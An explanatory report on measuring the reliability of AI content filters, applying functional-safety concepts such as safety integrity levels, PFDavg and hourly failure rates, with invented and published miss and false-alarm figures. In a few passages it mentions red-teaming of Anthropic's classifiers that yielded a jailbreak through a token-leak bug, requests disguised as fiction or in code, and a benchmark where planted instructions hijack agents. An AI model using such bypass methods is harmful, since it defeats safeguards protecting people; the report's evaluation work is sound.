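# Reliability metrics for AI content filters that act on every request

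## What a per-request content filter does and how it fails

A content filter for an AI model is a classifier, or a set of written rules, that checks each request to the model or each answer from it and blocks what it flags as harmful. Microsoft and Amazon build such filters into the services they use to sell access to language models, and Anthropic has developed its own to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who relies on a filter will want to know how often it fails, but that is hard to quantify.

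Engineers in chemical plants and on railways have measured the reliability of protective equipment for decades. Their field, functional safety, deals with automatic protection that must act correctly when something else goes wrong. Its general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, offers two measures: the average probability that the protection fails when a hazard requires it, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. People who test AI models by attacking them tend instead to report how much effort a successful attack took. One can also argue against giving any failure figure for a filter that has learned its behaviour from examples. Which of these approaches suits a content filter depends on what the filter does with a request.

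### From request to verdict

A content filter needs a written policy before it can act on requests, and in this report a *harmful request* means only one that the policy requires the filter to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the policy a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language from which they generate the examples that train the filter. Their sample rules for chemical weapons allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter with openly available weights, has 2,940 subcategories and ranks harms partly by how much legitimate material is similar to them. Little harmless material resembles child sexual abuse material, much more resembles material about drugs and fraud, and hate speech depends so much on context that the risk of blocking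 harmless text is high. Two filters with different policies can therefore disagree about a request without either of them failing, so a failure figure means little unless the reader knows the filter's policy.

The service usually checks the request first. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a rejected prompt produces an error message and no answer. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, which the filter also checks. The operator can hold the answer back until the filter has checked all of it, or stream it to the user in pieces while the filter checks it.

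When an answer is streamed, a service must choose between showing text sooner and scanning it first. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that Amazon's service, by default, holds each piece of the answer until it has been scanned. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends pieces immediately while the scan runs in the background, so the filter can block only the pieces that come after the detection. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an earlier edition of the Azure documentation, states that in a similar mode the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is about 170 words of English, which the user may already have read.

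The classifier produces a risk score, which the service compares with a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells filters, gives the rule for an answer *y*: pass *y* if S(*y*) ≤ τ, otherwise return nothing, where S is the risk score and τ the threshold. For a streamed answer, the service applies the rule repeatedly. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates after every token (a word or a piece of one) whether the complete answer will be harmful, using only the text written so far. The stream stops as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold.

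The choice of threshold is partly commercial. Microsoft grades content in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Its default setting blocks text from medium severity upwards but images from low severity upwards. A stricter setting catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material. The same classifier's failure rates therefore vary with the setting, and a published rate applies only to the setting at which it was measured.

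More recent filters work in stages, mainly to save money. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, so that it costs almost nothing to run. The probe scores every exchange, meaning the request together with the answer so far, because a coded answer can look innocent until one reads it beside the question. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a second and much larger classifier. A weighted sum then decides:

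z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or five in every 10,000 queries.

A harmful exchange can get past such a system at either stage. The probe may score it too low to send it to the larger classifier, or the combined score may be too low to block it. If the probe escalates a share *e* of harmful exchanges and the combined score blocks a share *b* of those, the system lets through a share 1 − *eb* of all harmful exchanges. With *e* at 99%, 1% would get through even if the second stage blocked every harmful exchange it received.

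### Why "guardrail" misleads

The industry usually calls all this machinery "guardrails". In the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced a study of the concept, safety researchers question whether it is an over-simplistic way to think about controlling the risks of AI, and they look to safety engineering for more specific and detailed controls. Staff at the digital agency dxw also debated whether to drop the term. *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) reports the objection that a rail on a cliff edge or motorway is a tangible and fairly predictable barrier, and that when it fails, people can usually see the damage and find where it happened.

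The objection to the word "guardrail" is a good one, because a filter has to tell harmful content from harmless content, while a rail stops whatever hits it. A filter's mistakes also leave no visible damage. A harmful answer that gets through looks the same in the service's records as the millions of answers that were fine. To count failures, one needs to know which harm the device should prevent, what it must do to prevent it, and when. The word "guardrail" specifies none of these, but functional safety has a term for each.

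### Safety functions, demands and dangerous failures

A *safety function* is an action that a protective system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. A *demand* is an event that requires the safety function. A *dangerous failure* is a failure that leaves the safety function unperformed when it is needed. IEC 61508 does not mention content filters, so applying these terms to them takes a little interpretation. The safe state is that no harmful answer reaches the user, and the safety function is to block. The demand is usually a harmful request, but it can also be a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, which is one reason to check outputs.

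A *miss* is a harmful request or answer that the filter lets through. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, under a stated mix of requests. The mix matters because a filter that catches nearly every blunt request may do far worse on disguised ones. A *false alarm* is a harmless request or answer that the filter blocks. False alarms annoy people and can drive customers away, but they leave the system in its safe state, so an engineer would not count them as dangerous failures.

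Dangerous failures happen in two different ways. The first is a misjudgement, in which the filter runs, computes a score and gets the answer wrong. Every miss, as defined above, is a misjudgement. It is caused by the text, so sending the same text to the same classifier again will generally produce the same score.

A filter can also fail by not running at all. According to Microsoft's documentation, if Azure's filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The calling application receives the ordinary status code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that entry. An application that does not check will show its users unfiltered text. Engineers call this failing open; a filter that fails closed refuses all requests until it recovers. While the outage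 lasts, every harmful request gets past Azure's filter, however blatant it is.

Some failures fit neither description well. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The safety function still failed, because its purpose is to block the text. In practice, this is closer to a filter that does not run than to a misjudgement, because better training of the classifier would not have helped. It is also a reason to test the complete service, since testing the classifier alone on the same texts would have recorded a success.

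### A valve that waits and a filter that never stops

A classic example of a functional safety device is the emergency shutdown valve on a gas line. It stays open for years while the plant runs normally, and has to close if the pressure climbs too high. Such a demand may come once in a decade or never. Engineers mainly worry that the valve has seized unnoticed in the meantime, so plants test their valves at intervals.

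A content filter runs on every request, which makes it one of the busiest protective devices. But almost all requests are harmless, so the filter needs to act on only a small fraction of them. In that respect it resembles a safety valve, which can sit idle for years.

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Its filter has a miss rate of 1%, so it misses one harmful request a day. It also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests.

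| Requests per day (invented figures) | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

The false alarm rate is at least realistic. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and Sharma and colleagues' earlier filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The share of harmful requests is a guess, and it is hard to do better for a real service, because counting harmful requests requires a judge more reliable than the filter.

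Even so, a few points from the table apply to any filter facing rare harm. About 99 of every 100 blocks hit harmless requests, although the filter treats 99.9% of harmless requests correctly. Overall accuracy, the share of all requests that the filter handles correctly, is also 99.9%. That measure is useless here, because a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.999%, getting only 100 requests in 10 million wrong. Unlike the valve, the filter gets one accidental benefit from its false alarms. It blocks about seven requests a minute, so an operator who watches that count would soon notice if the filter had stopped altogether, though the count would not reveal the single daily miss.

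IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new edition of the standard's definitions, has separate entries for low demand, high demand and continuous demand. Which of these applies to a content filter affects how engineers express its reliability.

### One miss, several rates

The miss rate of a filter that misses one harmful request a day depends on what the misses are divided by. If the filter receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, it misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, 1 in 10 million total requests, and about 0.04 requests an hour. The second figure sounds 100,000 times better than the first, but both describe the same filter on the same day. If traffic doubles and the share of harmful requests stays the same, misses per hour double and the other two rates don't change. If only the harmful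 share doubles, misses per hour and misses per total request both double, and the filter still misses 1 in 100 harmful requests.

These measures are easy to confuse. Kuamr and colleagues describe residual risk as the probability that harmful content "is generated and subsequently accepted" by the filter, which is a share of everything the model produces. But their formula is P(accept | harmful), the share of harmful content that the filter accepts. In the invented example, the verbal definition gives 1 in 10 million and the formula gives 1 in 100.

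Cunningham and colleagues divide flags by production queries, but they divide successful attacks by the queries of the people they recruited to attack the system. The second calculation gives one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. They also report that the attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in all, and that the serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Each of these figures is useful, but none is a miss rate, and converting one into another requires knowing how often real users send harmful requests and how hard those users try.

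## How functional safety standards classify such a filter

In IEC 61508, the choice between a per-demand figure and an hourly one depends on the safety function's *mode of operation*, meaning how often it has to act and whether it also works while nothing is wrong. IEC 61511, a related standard for process industries such as oil refining and chemicals, takes the same approach. Neither standard mentions content filters.

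### Low demand, high demand and continuous mode

In *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), the certification company Intertek quotes the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines three modes in which a safety function can operate. In *low demand mode*, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. In *high demand mode*, it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year. In *continuous mode*, it keeps the equipment in a safe state "as part of normal operation".

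IEC 61511 has almost the same definitions, according to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*. They point out that the standard never formally defines a demand, and they interpret the term as a predefined state or event that requires a response from the safety function.

Safety functions tend to operate in different demand modes in different industries. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, assign low demand mode to process plants, where a separate control system handles normal production and the safety system acts only when the control system fails. Machinery has high demand or continuous safety functions. Railway signalling operates in continuous mode, because setting signals and switches is always safety-critical.

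The reason for the division is that accidents come about differently. Guidance that IEC wrote and Omron reprints in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives this formula for low demand mode:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg

PFDavg is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. An accident occurs only if a demand arrives while the protective device is already broken. If demands arrive all the time, one follows almost immediately after the device breaks, so the hazard rate is the rate at which the device fails dangerously. The standard therefore measures high demand and continuous functions in dangerous failures per hour.

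The one-year boundary is a convention, and engineers have argued about it. The 1998 edition also required that demands on a low demand function occur no more than twice as often as its *proof tests*, the periodic checks that reveal hidden failures. This condition is d ≤ 2/T, where *d* is the demand rate and *T* is the time between proof tests. A valve with one demand a year and a proof test every three years did not meet this condition, so it was classed as high demand. Under the 2010 definitions, it is in low demand mode.

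The entry *mode of operation (SIL)* in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, still includes the older rule. Lundteigen and colleagues print the formula but explain it as at least two tests between demands, which is four times as strict. The consultancy Kenexis, in its functional safety podcast, calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and would classify functions by how often engineers test them.

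### The SIL tables

Each mode has a scale of *safety integrity levels* (SILs), four grades of required reliability from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. IEC 61508 prints one table for low demand mode and another for high demand and continuous mode together. The second uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The letters come from "probability of failure per hour", a name that the 2010 edition no longer uses. Here are both tables side by side, with a conversion of PFH into years in the last column:

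| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour | Average time between dangerous failures at that PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

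The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that receives one demand a year.

The software safety specialist Peter Ladkin explains some oddities of these tables in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. There is no SIL 0, so a low demand function that fails more than once in ten demands has no level. The lower limits restrict what a supplier may claim, although the SIL 4 row, read literally, requires a function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. According to IEC, these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Ladkin also finds "frequency" a strange word for SIL 4, since few systems ever run for close to 100 million hours.

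A SIL applies to a safety function, and one filter may perform several. Blocking help with nerve agents and blocking hate speech could be separate functions, with different demand rates and required SILs.

### Which mode fits a content filter

The answer depends on what counts as a demand. Take the invented service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

If every request counts as a demand, the filter faces 3.65 billion demands a year and is in high demand mode. This definition is easy to apply, because the operator only has to count traffic, but it is broader than the one engineers use. A gas plant's shutdown system measures the pressure constantly, and engineers do not call each measurement a demand. Similarly, a harmless request needs checking but does not require the filter to block anything.

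If only harmful requests are demands, the filter receives 36,500 demands a year, which is still well within high demand mode. This reading is the better of the two, but it makes the mode depend on the number of harmful requests, which the operator can only estimate. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a service with fewer than about 270 requests a day would receive less than one harmful request a year, putting its filter in low demand mode. A filter with a narrow function on a bigger service, such as blocking help with one rare kind of weapon, might also be in low demand mode. That classification could easily become wrong, since one persistent attacker can send several years' worth of demands in an afternoon.

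One can also argue that the filter operates in continuous mode, because it keeps the service safe as part of normal operation. According to the IEC's explanation, reprinted in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a safety system in demand mode has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. A filter that holds back every answer for checking, even the harmless ones, influences the service all the time. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course text *Functional Safety*, confirms that control functions of this kind belong to functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation.

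By the same criterion, a filter that scans in the background while the answer streams to the user is closer to demand mode, because it does not alter the stream until it detects something. A customer could therefore change the same classifier's mode by changing a setting.

This kind of uncertainty also arises outside AI. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) has separate headings for initiating events, demands and safety demands, and a further chapter on assigning the demand mode. For a busy content filter, the answer makes little difference, because high demand and continuous functions share a table, and IEC 61508 therefore leads to PFH on all three readings. Kenexis goes further and calls the difference between those two modes "a distinction without a difference".

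### The control engineer's safety filter

Control engineers use the term "safety filter" for software that resembles a content filter in several ways. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol et al., 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes software that sits between a learned controller and a machine. The filter continuously monitors the machine's state and the controller's commands, and it overrides or adjusts a command when the machine is about to leave a set of states that engineers have proved safe.

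One example is a vehicle moving at 6 metres per second towards an obstacle 8 metres away. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, but its controller does nothing. The stopping distance is v²/2a, or 3.6 metres, so the simplest filter brakes as hard as possible only when the vehicle is 3.6 metres from the obstacle. A smoother filter starts braking earlier because, at every time step, it picks the permitted command closest to the controller's command. It still checks every command but corrects only those that are not permitted, much as a content filter checks every request and blocks a few.

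Such a safety filter seems to operate in continuous mode as IEC 61508 defines it, because it keeps the machine in a safe state as part of normal operation. This is an inference from the standard's wording, but it gives some support for classifying a content filter the same way if every answer must pass the filter.

The comparison is less useful for judging how reliable a content filter is. For the vehicle, a short inequality relating distance and speed defines the safe states, and engineers can prove that braking in time keeps the vehicle within them. Deciding which text is harmful is the hard part of a content filter's job. No one has a formula for it, so the filter has to rely on an estimate learned from examples. Hess and colleagues warn that a safety filter's guarantee depends on identifying the harmful states correctly and on accurate models and measurements.

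### Whether edition 3 changes the answer

The definitions and tables above come from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. The third edition has been in preparation for years. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced the release of a committee draft in October 2022 and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". IEC circulated a later draft for a vote in February 2025.

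The third edition is close to completion, but the second is still in force. IEC lists the new edition of Part 1, which contains the general requirements and the SIL tables, as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. Voting on Parts 2, 5 and 7 closes on the same date. The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps to revise the standard, names edition 2 as the published edition on its *Standards Development* page and expects edition 3 in early 2027.

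The 2025 draft reorganizes the modes without changing how a filter is classified. In its draft of Part 4, IEC replaces the 2010 edition's single clause on the modes with separate entries and renames the last mode "continuous demand mode". But the draft of Part 1 still has a single table for high demand and continuous functions, with the same lower limits on what a supplier may claim. The filter in the example would be in high demand mode unless the final text raised the boundary from one demand a year to tens of thousands. The draft's new provisions on AI software could matter more to a learned filter, because they affect whether the standard covers it.

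### What PFDavg measures

A supplier who prefers a per-demand figure might turn to IEC 61511 instead. Lundteigen and colleagues report that it permits either the average PFD (PFDavg) or PFH for a high demand function and gives no guidance on choosing between them. The filter's miss rate is a poor fit for PFDavg, however, because PFDavg, despite its name, mostly concerns how long a broken device stays broken before anyone notices.

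A valve that has just passed its proof test almost certainly works, but from then on it may seize or corrode unnoticed. If such hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that the valve is already broken after *t* hours is about λt, as long as that number is small. The probability rises to about λτ by the next proof test, after τ hours. The test reveals any failure, the plant repairs the valve, and the probability falls back to about zero. Over several years, a graph of this probability has a sawtooth shape.

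PFDavg is the average height of the graph. Each tooth is a triangle, so the average is half the peak:

PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

Lundteigen and colleagues give hypothetical but realistic failure rates for a system that releases gas to a flare. Per million hours, the pressure sensor has 1 hidden dangerous failure, the control logic 0.1 and the valve 3, for a total of 4.1. With one proof test a year, PFDavg is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.018, which is within SIL 1. With a test every 2,439 hours, it is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. More frequent tests improve the rating of the same equipment because a failure has less time to stay hidden.

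An average of 0.018 also means the system is unavailable 1.8% of the time, or about six and a half days a year. IEC 61508 defines PFDavg as "mean unavailability". Marvin Rausand's textbook, which Ladkin quotes, describes it as the long-term proportion of time the device cannot perform its safety function.

In the flare example, Lundteigen and colleagues need a lower PFDavg, and so more proof tests, to keep the accident rate constant as demands become more frequent. Two demands a year require 3.6 tests a year, and 20 demands require about 36. They consider testing many times a year a burden on a real plant, partly because it wears out the equipment. The required PFH, however, does not depend on the demand rate.

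In both cases, that comes to 1.8 tests per demand. At the same ratio, a filter with 36,500 harmful requests a year would need a test about every eight minutes. This is practical for software, since a script could send the filter a known harmful request that often and check that it is blocked. The operator would soon learn of an outage, but not of other harmful requests that the filter lets through while running normally.

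### Why a miss rate is a different quantity

Ladkin argues that the per-demand failure probability of software is not PFDavg. His argument concerns software in general and applies readily to filters.

IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as *systematic*, meaning that a design or specification fault causes them and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Ladkin holds that statistics can still be used to study these failures, though some engineers conclude from the classification that it cannot. A program that fails on one input will always fail on it, but which inputs arrive may be a matter of chance. If harmful requests reach a filter at random from a stable mix, its miss rate is a probability even though the classifier is deterministic.

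A Bernoulli process, like a series of tosses of a biased coin, can model software that responds to demands. Every demand has the same probability *p* of failure, whatever happened before. For a filter, *p* is the miss rate. The model does not include time, so *p* is the same whether demands come once a second or once a decade. The average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), however, is an average over time, so calculating it requires a time interval.

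Ladkin then considers what might happen after the software fails:

- If it resets instantly, it is never unavailable, so PFDavg is zero whatever the value of *p*.
- If it takes some time to restart, it is unavailable during that time. PFDavg then depends on how demands are spread over time, which *p* does not reveal.
- If engineers treat it as unrepairable, because a corrected program is really a new program, PFDavg is again zero, provided that demands come far enough apart for the software to be ready for each one.

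He concludes that the two quantities "cannot strictly be compared". His intuitive explanation is that being unavailable is different from being available but unsuccessful.

A content filter can fail in both of these ways. By this reasoning, a filter that runs without interruption but misses 1% of harmful requests has a PFDavg of zero, which is better than even SIL 4 requires. A filter that judges every request correctly but is down for about nine hours a year, while the service carries on without it, would have a PFDavg of 0.001. PFDavg suits a seized valve, but for a content filter it would measure only the outages and leave out the misjudgements.

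Ladkin's case is open to objection. The IEC definition he quotes describes an unavailable item as one not in a state "to perform as required", and a critic could say that a filter about to pass a disguised request is not in such a state. But the filter's state is the same whether the next request is disguised or blatant. The critic would have to call it unavailable for one request and available for the other, which is an odd use of a word that normally describes a device over a period of time.

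A note to the standard's definition of PFDavg gives the critic a better argument. It says that demands themselves cause some failures, which tests cannot detect, and that engineers must include these failures with a probability per demand. A valve stem that snaps when the valve tries to close might be an example. A miss is somewhat similar because it also happens only when a demand arrives, though it leaves the filter undamaged. On a generous reading, the miss rate could be one part of PFDavg, but the supplier would also have to account for the time the filter spends out of action.

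The hourly measure avoids this difficulty. Ladkin finds that if software failures occur at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), that rate equals the PFH.

### Why "99.9% blocked" is not a SIL

If a supplier reports that its filter blocked 99.9% of harmful test requests, the miss rate is 0.001, which falls at the best end of SIL 2 in the low demand column. That figure alone does not justify advertising the filter as a SIL 2 device.

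However, the filter on the invented service does not operate in low demand mode. With 100 harmful requests a day, it would miss one every ten days, or about 0.004 an hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, so the filter's rate is about 400 times the limit. The low demand column also uses PFDavg, but the supplier measured a miss rate, which leaves out every hour in which the filter might be down.

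A supplier cannot claim a SIL from a number alone. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A supplier may claim that a function meets its target only after satisfying all the standard's requirements, which also cover how the system is specified, designed and checked. The hardware rules can also depend on the mode. Under IEC 61511, according to Lundteigen and colleagues, a SIL 2 function must keep working after one hardware fault in high demand mode but need not in low demand mode, so a supplier who used the wrong column could also end up with the wrong hardware.

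## The case for a failure probability per harmful request

Software reliability engineers and functional safety standards distinguish systems that answer separate demands from systems that work continuously. For the first kind, engineers estimate how likely the system is to fail on each demand. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies this practice to language models and accepts a single prompt with its answer as one demand when the service does little more than classify. A content filter fits that description because it judges each text separately.

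### The formula and its terms

Zhao gives this formula for the probability of a dangerous failure on demand:

PFD = Σ O(x, f(x)) × P(x)

The sum runs over every demand *x* the system might receive. For a filter, *x* is a harmful request and f(x) is the filter's verdict on it. The *oracle* O returns 1 if that verdict is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the *operational profile*, the probability that the next demand is *x*. The sum therefore weights each failure by how often the request that causes it occurs.

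Zhao takes the name PFD from IEC 61508 but says the equation illustrates how to test software and is not a prescribed IEC calculation. For a filter, the equation gives the miss rate, not PFDavg.

A real profile covers an enormous number of possible requests, so in practice one groups them. In this invented example, a filter has a miss rate of 1%:

| Kind of harmful request (invented figures) | Share of harmful requests | Share that the filter misses | Contribution to miss rate |
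|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Disguised as fiction | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Written in a code | 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| All | 100% | | 1.00% |

If coded requests rise to 10% of the total and blunt ones fall to 81%, the miss rate rises to 4.3%, even though the filter has not changed. Zhao reports a real case of the same effect. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By a simple weighted average, a user who asks nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

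A count of known weaknesses is a poor measure of reliability because it ignores how often each one causes a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A filter with a hundred obscure weaknesses may let through fewer harmful requests than a filter with one that attackers often use, provided that attackers don't find and share the obscure ones.

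The formula assumes an accurate oracle and a system whose configuration stays the same. The software must also be ready when the demand arrives. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a book chapter on software that acts on demand, treats a system of this kind as two separate processes. While the software is ready, it fails on a demand with a constant probability *p*. While it is unavailable, it fails on every demand. If outages take up a share *u* of the time and harmful requests arrive regardless of them, a harmful request gets past the filter with probability

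u + (1 − u) × p

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests when it is running and is down 0.1% of the time, and the service continues unfiltered during outages, about 1.1% of harmful requests would get through. To measure *p*, a tester has to exclude any request sent during an outage.

### Which requests to divide by

Zhao's formula can produce either the miss rate or the share of all requests that are misses, depending on whether the profile covers only harmful requests or all traffic. If π is the share of requests that are harmful and *m* is the miss rate, then

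misses per request = π × m

On the invented service, π is 1 in 100,000 and *m* is 1 in 100, so their product is 1 in 10 million. Another service that received only one harmful request in 10 million would also have 1 miss in 10 million requests if its filter blocked nothing, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

A failure rate over all requests depends on both the filter's quality and the share of requests that are harmful, so it improves whenever the service attracts more harmless traffic. The miss rate avoids this problem because it is calculated from harmful requests alone. For the same reason, it measures only half of the filter's *discrimination*, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A filter that blocked every request would have a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate should be reported with the false alarm rate.

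### One request, one conversation or one task

A user can make a harmful request in one message or spread it over ten. According to Zhao, an assessment must therefore define where a task begins and ends and what the system resets between tasks.

The same filter can look much better or worse depending on whether its failure probability is given per request or per conversation. Suppose a user sends ten different harmful requests in one conversation and the filter independently misses each with a probability of 1%. At least one gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If each answer is dangerous by itself, this is the failure probability per conversation, and it is nearly ten times the probability per request. But if the user gets nothing useful from fewer than all ten answers, the failure probability per conversation is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero.

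Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because the turns of a conversation influence each other. Ten requests may also be ten wordings of the same question. Zhao treats such wordings as versions of one demand, each with its own frequency, and warns that requests with the same meaning may not have the same risk of failure. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testing a filter with only one wording of each harmful question could therefore be misleading.

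The unit matters even more for *agents*, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, because one task can take many steps. Zhao suggests that the unit could be the complete task, and that assessors should consider harmful actions along the way even if the final answer looks correct. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares filters that check each action an agent proposes before it is carried out. The paper counts a harmful task as caught if the filter intervenes at any step. It also reports a stricter figure, the share of harmful tasks in which the filter intervenes before the first hazardous step.

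Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 caught 67.4% of harmful tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack the agent. By the stricter count, it caught 0.6%. Its miss rate was therefore 32.6% or 99.4%, depending on the count.

An operator needs to know the share of tasks in which Llama Guard 4 would have prevented the harm, which lies somewhere between the two counts. The looser count includes interventions after the damage. The stricter count leaves out interventions at the hazardous step itself, which would still be in time because the filter checks each action before it happens.

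False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a filter wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are again independent, it interrupts 4.9% of harmless tasks with 50 steps. Lin and colleagues allow for this when setting the threshold of their filter, DreamGuard. They run it on harmless tasks, record the highest risk score in each, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of those scores exceed it. This limits false alarms per task, which is the rate users notice.

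### Trading misses for false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize more generally that any attempt to reduce misses must increase false alarms or delays, or make the answers less useful.

Moving a classifier's threshold trades misses against false alarms, but a better classifier can reduce both. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as filters. Mistral-7B missed 10.2% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 40.3% of harmless ones. The larger Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% and raised false alarms on 18.6%.

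A catch rate alone can therefore make a filter look much better than it is. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of DreamGuard's training, it intervened in 100% of the harmful tasks in one benchmark, but also in 92.0% of the harmless tasks. The full version intervened in 77.2% of the harmful tasks and 9.8% of the harmless ones.

A filter's *precision*, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. It is only about 1% on the invented service, but would be 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A supplier could truthfully publish the 99.9% figure, and a customer who expected the same precision in use would be badly disappointed.

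Whether the invented filter's 10,000 false alarms a day are too many depends on what a miss costs. Hu compares filters with a formula for the average cost of errors per item:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

FA is the false alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the example, the filter prevents 99 misses a day but raises 10,000 false alarms, or about 101 for each miss prevented. An operator should run it only if λ is above 101. A λ that high is easy to accept when the requests concern nerve agents, but debatable when they concern mild insults.

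Suppose a lower threshold would halve the misses and double the false alarms. Every two days, it would prevent one more miss and add 20,000 false alarms. At low values of λ, very lax filters can score best under the formula. Hu finds that when at most 5% of the content is harmful, the best-scoring model is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54.1% of harmful items.

If a filter's score were a reliable probability of harm, it would be worth blocking every request that scored above 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% for λ = 101. But all six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Rescaling the scores with one constant per model reduced this calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Half of the test items were harmful, so an operator would need to correct the scores again for traffic in which harm is rare.

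Process engineers call it a *spurious trip* when a protective system shuts down a plant because of a false alarm. The SIL covers only failures to act, so some companies set a separate target for spurious trips, based on what a needless shutdown costs them. Spurious trips can also be dangerous, because starting up and shutting down are among the riskiest times for a plant.

A spurious trip usually comes from a fault inside the protective system, whereas a filter's false alarm comes from harmless text that resembles harmful text. Otherwise the two are much alike. Most false alarms are a nuisance, but blocking a question about first aid after a poisoning could do harm. Setting a separate target for needless interventions would suit filters too.

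### What published comparisons report

Two independent comparisons from 2026 give both error rates for a range of models. Hu used about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 specialised filters on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, of which 57% were harmful. They also tested them on 5,000 answers that four language models had written to such prompts, of which 45% were harmful. Some of the results are:

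| Model | Source | Texts judged | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Wu and colleagues | 1,993 prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Wu and colleagues | 5,000 answers | 10.60% | 14.76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hu | about 1,400 items | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Hu | about 1,400 items | 19.4% | 9.7% |
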